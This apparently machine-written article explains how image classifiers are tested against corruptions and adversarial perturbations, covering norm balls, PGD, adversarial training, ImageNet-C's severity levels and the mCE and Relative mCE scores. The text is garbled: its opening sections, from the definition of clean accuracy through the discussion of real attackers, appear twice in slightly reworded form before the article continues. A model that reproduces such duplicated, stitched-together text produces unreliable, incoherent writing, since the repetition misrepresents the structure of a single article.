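# Testing image classifiers on corruptions outside norm balls, and how the size of a distortion is set

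## Corruptions, norm balls and why the size of a distortion matters

An image classifier is a program, nowadays usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "stop sign". The program receives the picture as a long list of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels high and 224 wide has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, each running from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright) or, on the other common scale, from 0 to 255. Researchers judge a classifier first of all by its clean accuracy, the share of undistorted test images that it labels correctly. With $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label and $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution that supplies the test images, clean accuracy is

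$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[f(x)=y].$$

Two collections of labelled images, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, recur throughout this field. ImageNet is the larger, and Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe the yearly competition that made it the standard benchmark. The 2012 edition has 1,000 classes, around 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images, according to *Training Convolutional Networks with Web Images* (2018). Some experiments use only a tenth of the classes. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, kept the 100 whose identifier is a multiple of 10 in WordNet, the hierarchy of concepts behind ImageNet's categories. CIFAR-10 is far smaller. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in 10 classes,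 with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

A classifier that is accurate on clean images may still misclassify foggy ones. A corruption is a function that distorts an image without changing its correct label. Typical examples are fog, blur, warping and JPEG compression. Nearly every corruption has an adjustable strength, such as the density of the fog or the width of the blur. A severity level is a numbered setting of that strength, usually from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong). When an attacker chooses the distortion, the corresponding quantity is the distortion budget ε, the largest distortion the attack may use, measured in the attack's own parameters.

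### Average case and worst case

There are two quite different ways to turn a set of corruptions into a score. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the paper that introduced the ImageNet-C suite, define corruption robustness as an average. Let $C$ be a set of corruptions, each with a probability that roughly matches how often it turns up in the world. Average-case robustness is then

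$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,(f(c(x))=y)\big].$$

The draw of $c$ takes no account of the classifier, so every model faces the same fog. In the worst case, by contrast, somebody picks the distortion after examining the classifier. Write $S_\varepsilon(x)$ for all the distorted versions of $x$ that the budget allows. Worst-case robustness is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\min_{x'\in S_\varepsilon(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\Big],$$

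where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An image counts as a success only if the classifier labels every allowed version of it correctly. (Hendrycks and Dietterich put the minimum outside the probability, which read literally would make a single perturbation serve for all images. The image-by-image form here follows Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, who built the ImageNet-UA suite of optimised corruptions, and it is the form that attacks approximate in practice.)

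A distortion that almost never occurs barely changes a classifier's average accuracy, but it alone can set the minimum, which may be far lower. In tests by Kaufmann and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used network design, correctly labelled 76.1% of clean ImageNet images and 0.0% of the same images after an attack that changed no colour value by more than 4/255.

That attack belongs to the family on which most worst-case research has concentrated, the norm-bounded perturbations. The attacker adds a list of changes $\delta$ to the pixel values and must keep its size below ε. "Size" here means one of three norms:

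$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\Big(\sum_i\delta_i^2\Big)^{1/2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes, L2 is straight-line distance, and L∞ is the size of the largest change to any single value. The images within distance ε of the original form a norm ball around it.

Adversarial training is the standard defence against such attacks: the network trains on images that an attack has just distorted, so that it learns to resist that attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts,

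$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximisation searches the allowed set $S$ for the most damaging change to each image, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce the damage. On CIFAR-10 their network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. The guarantee they sought covers only changes inside $S$, which in their experiments was an L∞ ball.

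The usual way to solve the inner part is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) still describes as the most widely used method. PGD starts somewhere in the ball around $x$ and repeats the step

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which to change each colour value to raise the loss. The algorithm moves every value by a small step α in that direction, and the projection Π then returns the image to the ball if it is outside. For L∞, this means clipping each change to at most ε. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that other gradient methods would do little better,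 though it cannot exclude an isolated, much worse image in the ball. Accuracy against PGD is therefore an upper bound on worst-case robustness, and the bound can be very loose if the attack is badly tuned.

### A slightly brighter picture

Suppose 0.1 is added to each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 photograph on the 0-to-1 scale. The L∞ size of this change is 0.1, or 25.5/255, and its L2 size is 0.1 × √150,528, about 38.8. (Values already close to 1 are capped at 1 and change by less, so the true L2 size may be a little lower.) Common budgets are much smaller. Kaufmann and colleagues attack their models at an L∞ budget of 4/255 and train one of their comparison models at an L2 budget of 5. The change is more than six times the first budget and nearly eight times the second, yet the photograph is only slightly brighter and nobody would have trouble saying what it shows.

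Randomly adding or subtracting 0.1 at each value, instead of always adding it, leaves all three norms unchanged because none of them depends on the sign of a change, but it fills the photograph with grain. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, show such a pair of images, using a constant of 20 on the 0-to-255 scale. On the structural similarity index (SSIM), where 1 means identical, the brightened image scores 0.982 and the grainy one 0.403. Wang and Bovik also shift a portrait slightly to one side, which does almost no harm to its perceived quality but produces a squared error of about 870. Blurring and JPEG compression plainly harm the picture's perceived quality, yet each produces a squared error of only roughly 310.

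SSIM is itself a formula, so it would be better to ask people. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) did this in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* with 42 participants, after excluding 26 others who failed attention checks. Each participant used arrow keys to strengthen a distortion until they could just tell the picture from the original. For a photograph of a macaw, L2 size did not match visibility. The median participant noticed a PGD perturbation at an L2 size of about 1,049 (on the 0-to-255 scale), but noticed a shift of every colour value by the same amount towards the middle of the range only at about 4,402.

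A further comparison in the same experiment makes it unlikely that another norm would do better. The researchers changed 288 red values in a photograph of a cat, all by the same amount, either at scattered points or around the eyes. Every L<sub>p</sub> norm gives the two changes the same size, but participants noticed the scattered one at a median strength of 62 and the one around the eyes at 37. The experiment used only three photographs, and viewers could go back to the original, which a real observer often cannot do. But the claim under test was that one norm fits human perception on all images, and one clear counterexample is enough to refute it. Sen and colleagues found that SSIM and distances between a network's internal features also failed to fit their data, so giving up norms does not by itself solve the problem.

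A norm therefore does not rank changes like these by visibility, and visibility may not be the right measure anyway. A person would probably notice the change in the brightened photograph when it is beside its original, and would certainly notice heavy fog. For testing classifiers, it is more useful to know whether a person can still tell what the picture shows.

### Attackers are not held to small norms

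Security motivated much of the work on norm balls, because an attacker could fool a machine unnoticed with a change too small for people to see. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which real attackers are in that position. They found that well over fifty papers used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives an image drawn at random and may alter it only within a small L<sub>p</sub> ball.

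The real attackers that Gilmer and colleagues describe work under looser rules. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match get past an automatic copyright filter by cropping the video or filming a television screen. Their viewers notice the alteration but don't mind, because they can still watch the fight. Spammers who put advertisements into images compose the whole image themselves, so it doesn't have to resemble an original. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. These attackers have to preserve content or deliver a payload, and in some cases they only have to avoid suspicion. The strictest rule requires the altered image to be indistinguishable from a given original. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a compelling real case of an attacker bound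 by that rule and found none.

In a small experiment, Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defence at the time for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. This was the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its L∞ ball of size 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background around each digit, by any amount. The digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a straight line across the image at a random angle without access to the network's parameters, needed a median of 6 attempts to produce an error.

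The paper presents its security scenarios as sketches rather than full analyses of particular systems. One co-author, Ian Goodfellow, disagrees with some points in the main text, including the claim that a defence which lowers clean accuracy should count as making a system less secure. He replies that the number of errors often matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and he defends research on small norms as basic research that may bear on security later. I still think the narrower conclusion is well supported, namely that robustness inside a norm ball cannot substitute for robustness to all the other changes that leave a picture recognisable.

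## Corruptions, norm balls and why the size of a distortion matters

An image classifier is a program, nowadays usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "stop sign". The program receives the picture as a long list of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels high and 224 wide has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, each running from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright) or, on the other common scale, from 0 to 255. Researchers judge a classifier first of all by its clean accuracy, the share of undistorted test images that it labels correctly. With $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label and $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution that supplies the test images, clean accuracy is

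$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[f(x)=y].$$

Two collections of labelled images, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, recur throughout this field. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly competition that draws on ImageNet. The 2012 edition has 1,000 classes, around 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images, according to *Training Convolutional Networks with Web Images* (2018). Some experiments use only a tenth of the classes. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), for example, uses the 100 whose identifier in WordNet, the hierarchy of concepts behind ImageNet's categories, is a multiple of 10. CIFAR-10 is far smaller, with 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in 10 classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*).

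A classifier that is accurate on clean images may still misclassify foggy ones. A corruption is a function that distorts an image without changing its correct label, such as fog, blur, warping or JPEG compression. Nearly every corruption has an adjustable strength, such as the density of the fog or the width of the blur. A severity level is a numbered setting of that strength, usually from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong). When an attacker chooses the distortion, the corresponding quantity is the distortion budget ε, which is the largest distortion allowed, measured in the attack's own parameters.

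### Average case and worst case

There are two quite different ways to turn a set of corruptions into a score. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the paper that introduced the ImageNet-C suite, define corruption robustness as an average. Let $C$ be a set of corruptions, each with a probability that roughly matches how often it turns up in the world. Average-case robustness is then

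$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,(f(c(x))=y)\big].$$

The draw of $c$ takes no account of the classifier, so every model faces the same fog. In the worst case, by contrast, somebody picks the distortion after examining the classifier. Write $S_\varepsilon(x)$ for all the distorted versions of $x$ that the budget allows. Worst-case robustness is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\min_{x'\in S_\varepsilon(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\Big],$$

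where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An image counts as a success only if the classifier labels every allowed version of it correctly. (Hendrycks and Dietterich put the minimum outside the probability, which read literally would make a single perturbation serve for all images. The image-by-image form here follows Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, who built the ImageNet-UA suite of optimised corruptions, and it is the form that attacks approximate in practice.)

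A distortion that almost never occurs barely changes average accuracy, but it alone can determine worst-case accuracy. Worst-case accuracy can also be far below clean accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used network design, which correctly labelled 76.1% of clean ImageNet images but 0.0% after an attack that changed no colour value by more than 4/255.

That attack belongs to the family on which most worst-case research has concentrated, the norm-bounded perturbations. The attacker adds a list of changes $\delta$ to the pixel values and must keep its size within ε. "Size" here usually means one of three norms:

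$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\Big(\sum_i\delta_i^2\Big)^{1/2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

L1 distance adds up the sizes of all the changes, L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. The images within distance ε of the original form a norm ball around it.

Adversarial training is the standard defence against such attacks: the network trains on images that an attack has just distorted, so that it learns to resist that attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts,

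$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximisation searches the allowed set $S$ for the most damaging change to each image, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce the damage. On CIFAR-10 their network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. The guarantee they sought covers only changes inside $S$, which in their experiments was an L∞ ball.

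The usual way to solve the inner part is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) still describes as the most widely used method. PGD starts somewhere in the ball around $x$ and repeats the step

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which changing each colour value raises the loss. The algorithm moves every value by a small step α in that direction, and the projection Π then returns the image to the ball if the step took it outside. For L∞, the projection clips each change to at most ε. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that other gradient methods would do little better,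 though it doesn't rule out an isolated image with a much higher loss somewhere in the ball. Accuracy against PGD is therefore an upper bound on true worst-case robustness, and the bound can be very loose if the attack is badly tuned.

### A slightly brighter picture

Adding 0.1 to every one of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 photograph, on a 0-to-1 scale, makes it slightly brighter. The change has an L∞ size of 0.1, or 25.5/255, and an L2 size of 0.1 × √150,528, about 38.8. The true L2 size may be a little lower, because values already close to 1 reach the maximum and move by less. Common budgets are much smaller. Kaufmann and colleagues attack their models at an L∞ budget of 4/255 and train one of their comparison models at an L2 budget of 5. The brightening is more than six times that L∞ budget and nearly eight times that L2 budget, yet people can still easily tell what the photograph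 shows.

If a coin toss decides whether each value rises or falls by 0.1, all three norms stay the same, because none of them depends on the sign of a change, but the photograph is now full of grain. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, show a brightened and a grainy image made this way, with changes of 20 on the 0-to-255 scale. On the structural similarity index (SSIM), where 1 means identical, the brightened image scores 0.982 and the grainy one 0.403. They also shift a portrait slightly to one side, which barely harms its perceived quality but gives a squared error of about 870. The error is only roughly 310 for a blurred copy and for a JPEG-compressed one, though both are plainly lower in quality.

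SSIM is also a formula, so it is better to ask people. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested 42 participants, after excluding 26 others who failed attention checks. Each participant strengthened a distortion until the picture looked just noticeably different from the original. On a photograph of a macaw, the median participant noticed a PGD perturbation at an L2 size of about 1,049 (on the 0-to-255 scale), but noticed an equal shift of every colour value towards the middle of the range only at about 4,402. L2 size therefore does not measure how visible a distortion is.

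Another comparison in the same experiment makes it unlikely that a different norm would do better. The researchers changed 288 red values in a photograph of a cat, all by the same amount, either at scattered points or around the eyes. Every $L_p$ norm gives the two changes the same size, but participants noticed the scattered change at a median strength of 62 and the one around the eyes at 37. The experiment used only three photographs, and viewers could look back at the original, which a real observer often cannot do. But the claim under test was that one norm fits human perception on all images, and one clear counterexample is enough to refute it. Giving up norms does not by itself solve the problem, since Sen and colleagues found that SSIM and distances between a network's internal features also failed to fit their data.

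A norm therefore does not rank changes like these by how visible they are. Visibility may also be the wrong measure for testing classifiers, since a person would probably notice the change in the brightened photograph beside its original, and would certainly notice heavy fog. It is more useful to ask whether a person can still tell what the picture shows.

### Real attackers and small norms

Security motivated much of the work on norm balls, because an attacker could fool a machine unnoticed with a change too small for people to see. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked which real attackers are in that position. They found that well over fifty papers used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly drawn image and may alter it only within a small $L_p$ ball.

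The real attackers that Gilmer and colleagues describe work under looser rules. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match get past an automatic copyright filter by cropping the video or filming a television screen. Their viewers can see the alteration but do not mind, since they can still watch the fight. Spammers who put advertisements into images compose the whole image from scratch, so there is no original for it to stay close to. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. The main constraint on these attackers is that they must preserve some content or deliver some payload. The strictest rule requires the altered image to be indistinguishable from a given original, and Gilmer and colleagues looked for a compelling real case of it but found none.

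Gilmer and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, the best defence at the time for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken this network within its L∞ ball of size 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background around each digit, by as much as they liked. The digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. They also tried a cruder attack, drawing a straight line across the image at a random angle. It required no access to the network's parameters and took a median of 6 attempts to produce an error.

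The paper describes its security scenarios as sketches rather than full analyses of particular systems, and one co-author, Ian Goodfellow, disagrees with some of its points. The main text argues that a defence which lowers clean accuracy should count as making a system less secure. Goodfellow replies that the number of errors often matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. He also defends research on small norms as basic research that may bear on security later. Even with these caveats, the norm ball is inadequate as a general test, because a network can be robust inside it and still fail on other changes that leave the picture easily recognisable, as the MNIST experiment showed.

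### Putting strengths on a common scale

Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a small norm ball has a practical advantage. An image close enough to a labelled one should have the same label, so nobody needs to check it. Outside the ball, the label may no longer hold. Fog, for example, can be thin enough to hardly alter a photograph or thick enough to leave only a grey rectangle. If a test suite makes a distortion too weak, every model keeps roughly its clean accuracy and looks robust. If the distortion is so strong that it destroys the label, we can't learn anything about the classifier from a low score, because a person could not have answered correctly either.

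Comparing distortions raises the same difficulty. Suppose a model scores 70% under fog and 50% under blur. Either the model handles blur badly or the blur was stronger, and we can't tell which from the two scores alone. Comparing the raw parameters doesn't help, because they have different units. In the attacks of Kang and colleagues, ε limits the change in colour value for the L∞ attack, the displacement of pixels for a warping attack, and the change in compressed coefficients for a JPEG attack. An ε of 1 is the weakest setting they use for L∞ and the strongest they use for JPEG. When they deliberately picked mismatched ranges, the L1 and warping attacks looked stronger than they did in the full results.

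Every suite therefore needs some form of severity calibration, the choice of severity levels or budgets by a stated criterion. (The term has nothing to do with the calibration of a model's predicted probabilities.) Designers have used four kinds of yardstick:

- The errors of a fixed classifier, the reference model, can set or normalise the difficulty of a corruption, as when Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network.
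- For optimised corruptions, the accuracy that adversarially trained models reach against an attack can show which budgets are mild and which are severe.
- A computed measure of image similarity can rate how far the distorted picture lies from the original, whether by comparing brightness, contrast and structure, as in the SSIM of Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, or by comparing a network's internal activations, as in the LPIPS distance that *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) adopts.
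- People can look at the distorted images and say what they see, which tests label preservation, the requirement that the original class still be recognisable, directly.

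## Fixed severity levels scored against a reference model: ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Each corruption has five severity levels, which gives 75 test conditions and 3.75 million corrupted images. According to *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026), this design established the common pattern for corruption benchmarks. The corruptions fall into four groups, and each group has one extra corruption outside the main test.

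| Group | Test corruptions | Extra corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | speckle noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturation |

Most of these corruptions imitate effects seen in real photographs. Shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and zoom blur appears when a camera moves rapidly towards an object. Where possible, Hendrycks and Dietterich also vary the corruption within a severity level, for example by giving each image a different fog cloud.

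The ImageNet-C test images are fixed files. In the notes to their public code, Hendrycks and Dietterich say they strongly prefer that people use these files rather than recompute the corruptions, so that everyone tests on identical images. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression artefacts.

A classifier should not be trained on the corruptions used to test it. People cope well with distortions they have never seen, such as a new Instagram filter, and Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure the same ability in networks. An earlier version of their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), ruled out training on any of the 75 conditions. In 2019 they instead discouraged such training and asked researchers to state clearly whether they had done it.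 Cropping, mirroring and distortions that are not in the test, such as uniform noise, remain acceptable in training.

The four extra corruptions are for tuning. Researchers can compare two versions of a method on speckle noise and Gaussian blur, for example, without touching the test set. Gaussian blur is similar to defocus blur, which is in the test set, so tuning on it may reveal something about the test. How much it reveals depends on how well resistance to one blur carries over to another, and Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on a single type of blur was not enough to handle other types. Some researchers also use the tuning corruptions for testing. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), for example, tests models on all 19 corruptions, and a score over 19 is not comparable with one over the standard 15.

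### What a severity level is

A level is a row of numbers in the program that makes the corruption. For Gaussian noise there is one number, σ. The program adds an independent random amount to each colour value, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ on the 0-to-1 scale, and clips the result to the allowed range. For defocus blur the main number is a radius: the program replaces each pixel by an average over a disc of that radius, after slightly softening the disc's edge. YAMLE, a machine-learning library with an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code, has these settings:

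| Setting | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise σ, large images | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Gaussian noise σ, images up to 32 pixels | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Defocus radius in pixels, large images | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Defocus radius in pixels, images up to 32 pixels | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Even the mildest noise is far outside the usual norm balls. In a 224 × 224 image, its L2 size before clipping is about 0.08 × √150,528 ≈ 31, six times the L2 budget of 5 that Kaufmann and colleagues used in training. At level 5, the noise has an L2 size of about 147, and the defocus disc is 21 pixels across, nearly a tenth of the image's width.

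Hendrycks and Dietterich do not explain how they chose the numbers. They say only that corruptions occur at varying intensities and that theirs range from "negligible to pulverizing". The code in YAMLE has no comment on the choice either. The numbers follow no common rule. The noise grows by a factor of about 1.5 with each level, while brightness rises in equal steps of 0.1. The designers may have looked at the images and picked settings that seemed reasonable, but that is a guess. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* points out that in research on image quality, by contrast, designers intend equal steps in severity to reflect equal changes in appearance.

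For some corruptions, the levels do not lie on a single scale. Levels 3 and 4 of fog have the same overall strength and differ only in the texture of the cloud. The saturation corruption multiplies colour saturation by 0.3 at level 1 and by 0.1 at level 2, which leaves the picture almost grey. It then multiplies saturation by 2 at level 3 and by 20 at level 5, which makes the colours garish. A classifier that depends heavily on colour might well do worse at level 2 than at level 3.

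ImageNet-C's five severity levels also leave gaps in the range of distortion. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) compares ImageNet-C with images whose parameters come from a continuous range, using a score for how much each image has visibly changed. ImageNet-C contains no defocused images with a score below 0.2 or above 0.8, although the corruption can produce both. Its brightened images mostly score between 0.4 and 0.8, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 for the continuous set. An average over the five levels therefore measures performance only at those settings, and a model could behave quite differently on fainter or heavier blur.

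The same severity level can mean a different amount of distortion at another image size. CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to the small images of CIFAR-10, but the table shows that its noise at level 5 is only between levels 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C. CIFAR-10-C is convenient for early experiments because small images are quicker to test. However, in 2018 Hendrycks and Dietterich reported that results on 32 × 32 images did not predict corruption robustness on larger ones. Their 2019 paper includes CIFAR-10-C but does not repeat this warning. It still seems wise to remember it when a method has good results on CIFAR-10-C alone.

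### Corruption Error, mCE and Relative mCE

The error rates under different corruptions are far apart. AlexNet, the reference model, mislabels 43.5% of clean images. Averaged over the five levels, it mislabels 56.5% of brightened images and 92.3% of those with impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by these errors to make the corruptions more comparable. Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of images that classifier $f$ mislabels under corruption $c$ at level $s$. The Corruption Error is

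$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

and the mean Corruption Error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}^f_c.$$

Researchers usually multiply both by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower scores are better. Because each sum has five terms, a Corruption Error is also the ratio of the classifier's average error rate to AlexNet's. On Gaussian noise, AlexNet's average error is 88.6% and ResNet-50's Corruption Error is 80, so ResNet-50's average error is 0.80 × 88.6 ≈ 71%.

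Dividing by the baseline's error also sets how much each corruption counts. One extra percentage point of error raises a model's Corruption Error by 1/0.565 ≈ 1.8 points for brightness but only 1/0.923 ≈ 1.1 points for impulse noise. As Hendrycks and Dietterich remark, any baseline gives a usable score, even one that is always wrong, which would make the score a plain average of error rates. But two baselines may rank a pair of models in opposite orders, because they weight the corruptions differently.

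A low mCE can come from resisting corruptions or simply from being accurate to begin with. To separate the two, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the clean error $E_{\text{clean}}$ before dividing:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}.$$

The average over the 15 corruptions is the Relative mCE. (The inner brackets are missing from the original formula, but the published figures fit this reading. For ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise, (70.9 − 23.9) / (88.6 − 43.5) ≈ 1.04, and the published value is 104.)

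The two scores can move in opposite directions, as in the following invented example with only two corruptions. The error rates under fog and blur are averages over the five severity levels.

| | Clean error | Error under fog | Error under blur | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 80% | 60% | 100 | 100 |
| Old model | 30% | 64% | 48% | 80 | 87.5 |
| New model | 20% | 60% | 42% | 72.5 | 105 |

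For the new model, mCE is the average of 60/80 and 42/60, which is 0.725. Relative mCE is the average of (60 − 20)/(80 − 40) = 1.00 and (42 − 20)/(60 − 40) = 1.10, which is 1.05. The new model makes fewer errors than the old one in every column, so its mCE is better. But fog raises its error rate by 40 points and blur by 22, compared with 34 and 18 for the old model, so its Relative mCE is worse.

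The new model is the better choice for use in fog because it labels more foggy images correctly. Relative mCE is useful for checking whether progress on corrupted images goes beyond progress on clean ones, but it is a poor target to optimise. A program that answers "panda" to every picture is wrong on 99.9% of ImageNet's images, corrupted or not, so its Relative mCE is 0, a perfect score, even though its mCE is about 129.

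Relative mCE is also sensitive to corruptions that raise AlexNet's error only slightly, because dividing by a small increase magnifies differences between models. JPEG compression adds only 17.2 points to AlexNet's error. SqueezeNet, a compact network with nearly the same clean error as AlexNet, has a Relative Corruption Error of 229 on JPEG. Without JPEG, its Relative mCE would be about 110 instead of 117.9.

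### The 2019 results

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a series of networks that had trained only on clean ImageNet images. The table gives five of them.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell by almost a quarter, while the Relative mCE hardly changed. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, AlexNet's error is about 79% and ResNet-50's is about 61%. Corruption adds about 35 points to AlexNet's clean error and 37 to ResNet-50's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy explained most of the drop in mCE, and that robustness itself had barely changed.

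The conclusion holds for that stretch of history and for those networks. ResNeXt-50 is only one point better than ResNet-50 on clean images, yet its mCE is 8.5 points lower and its Relative mCE falls well below 100. The larger ResNeXt-101 does better still. Clean accuracy alone would not have revealed so large a difference, and this is a good argument for running the test. (All of these scores are now history; even for ResNet-50, the public leaderboard of Hendrycks and Dietterich later recorded an mCE of 53.6 with a different training method.)

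### ImageNet-P and the flip rate

ImageNet-P, the companion suite, contains short sequences of slightly altered images and tests whether a classifier keeps giving the same answer. In one sequence the picture slides to the side one pixel at a time, and in others it rotates, changes scale or grows brighter. There are ten kinds of perturbation, and each sequence has more than 30 frames. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, the flip probability under perturbation $p$ is

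$$\mathrm{FP}^f_p=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big\{f(x^{(i)}_j)\neq f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\big\},$$

the share of steps at which the answer changes. Noise has no natural order in time, so for the noise sequences each frame's answer is compared with the answer on the clean first frame. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability gives the flip rate, and the average over the ten perturbations is the mean flip rate.

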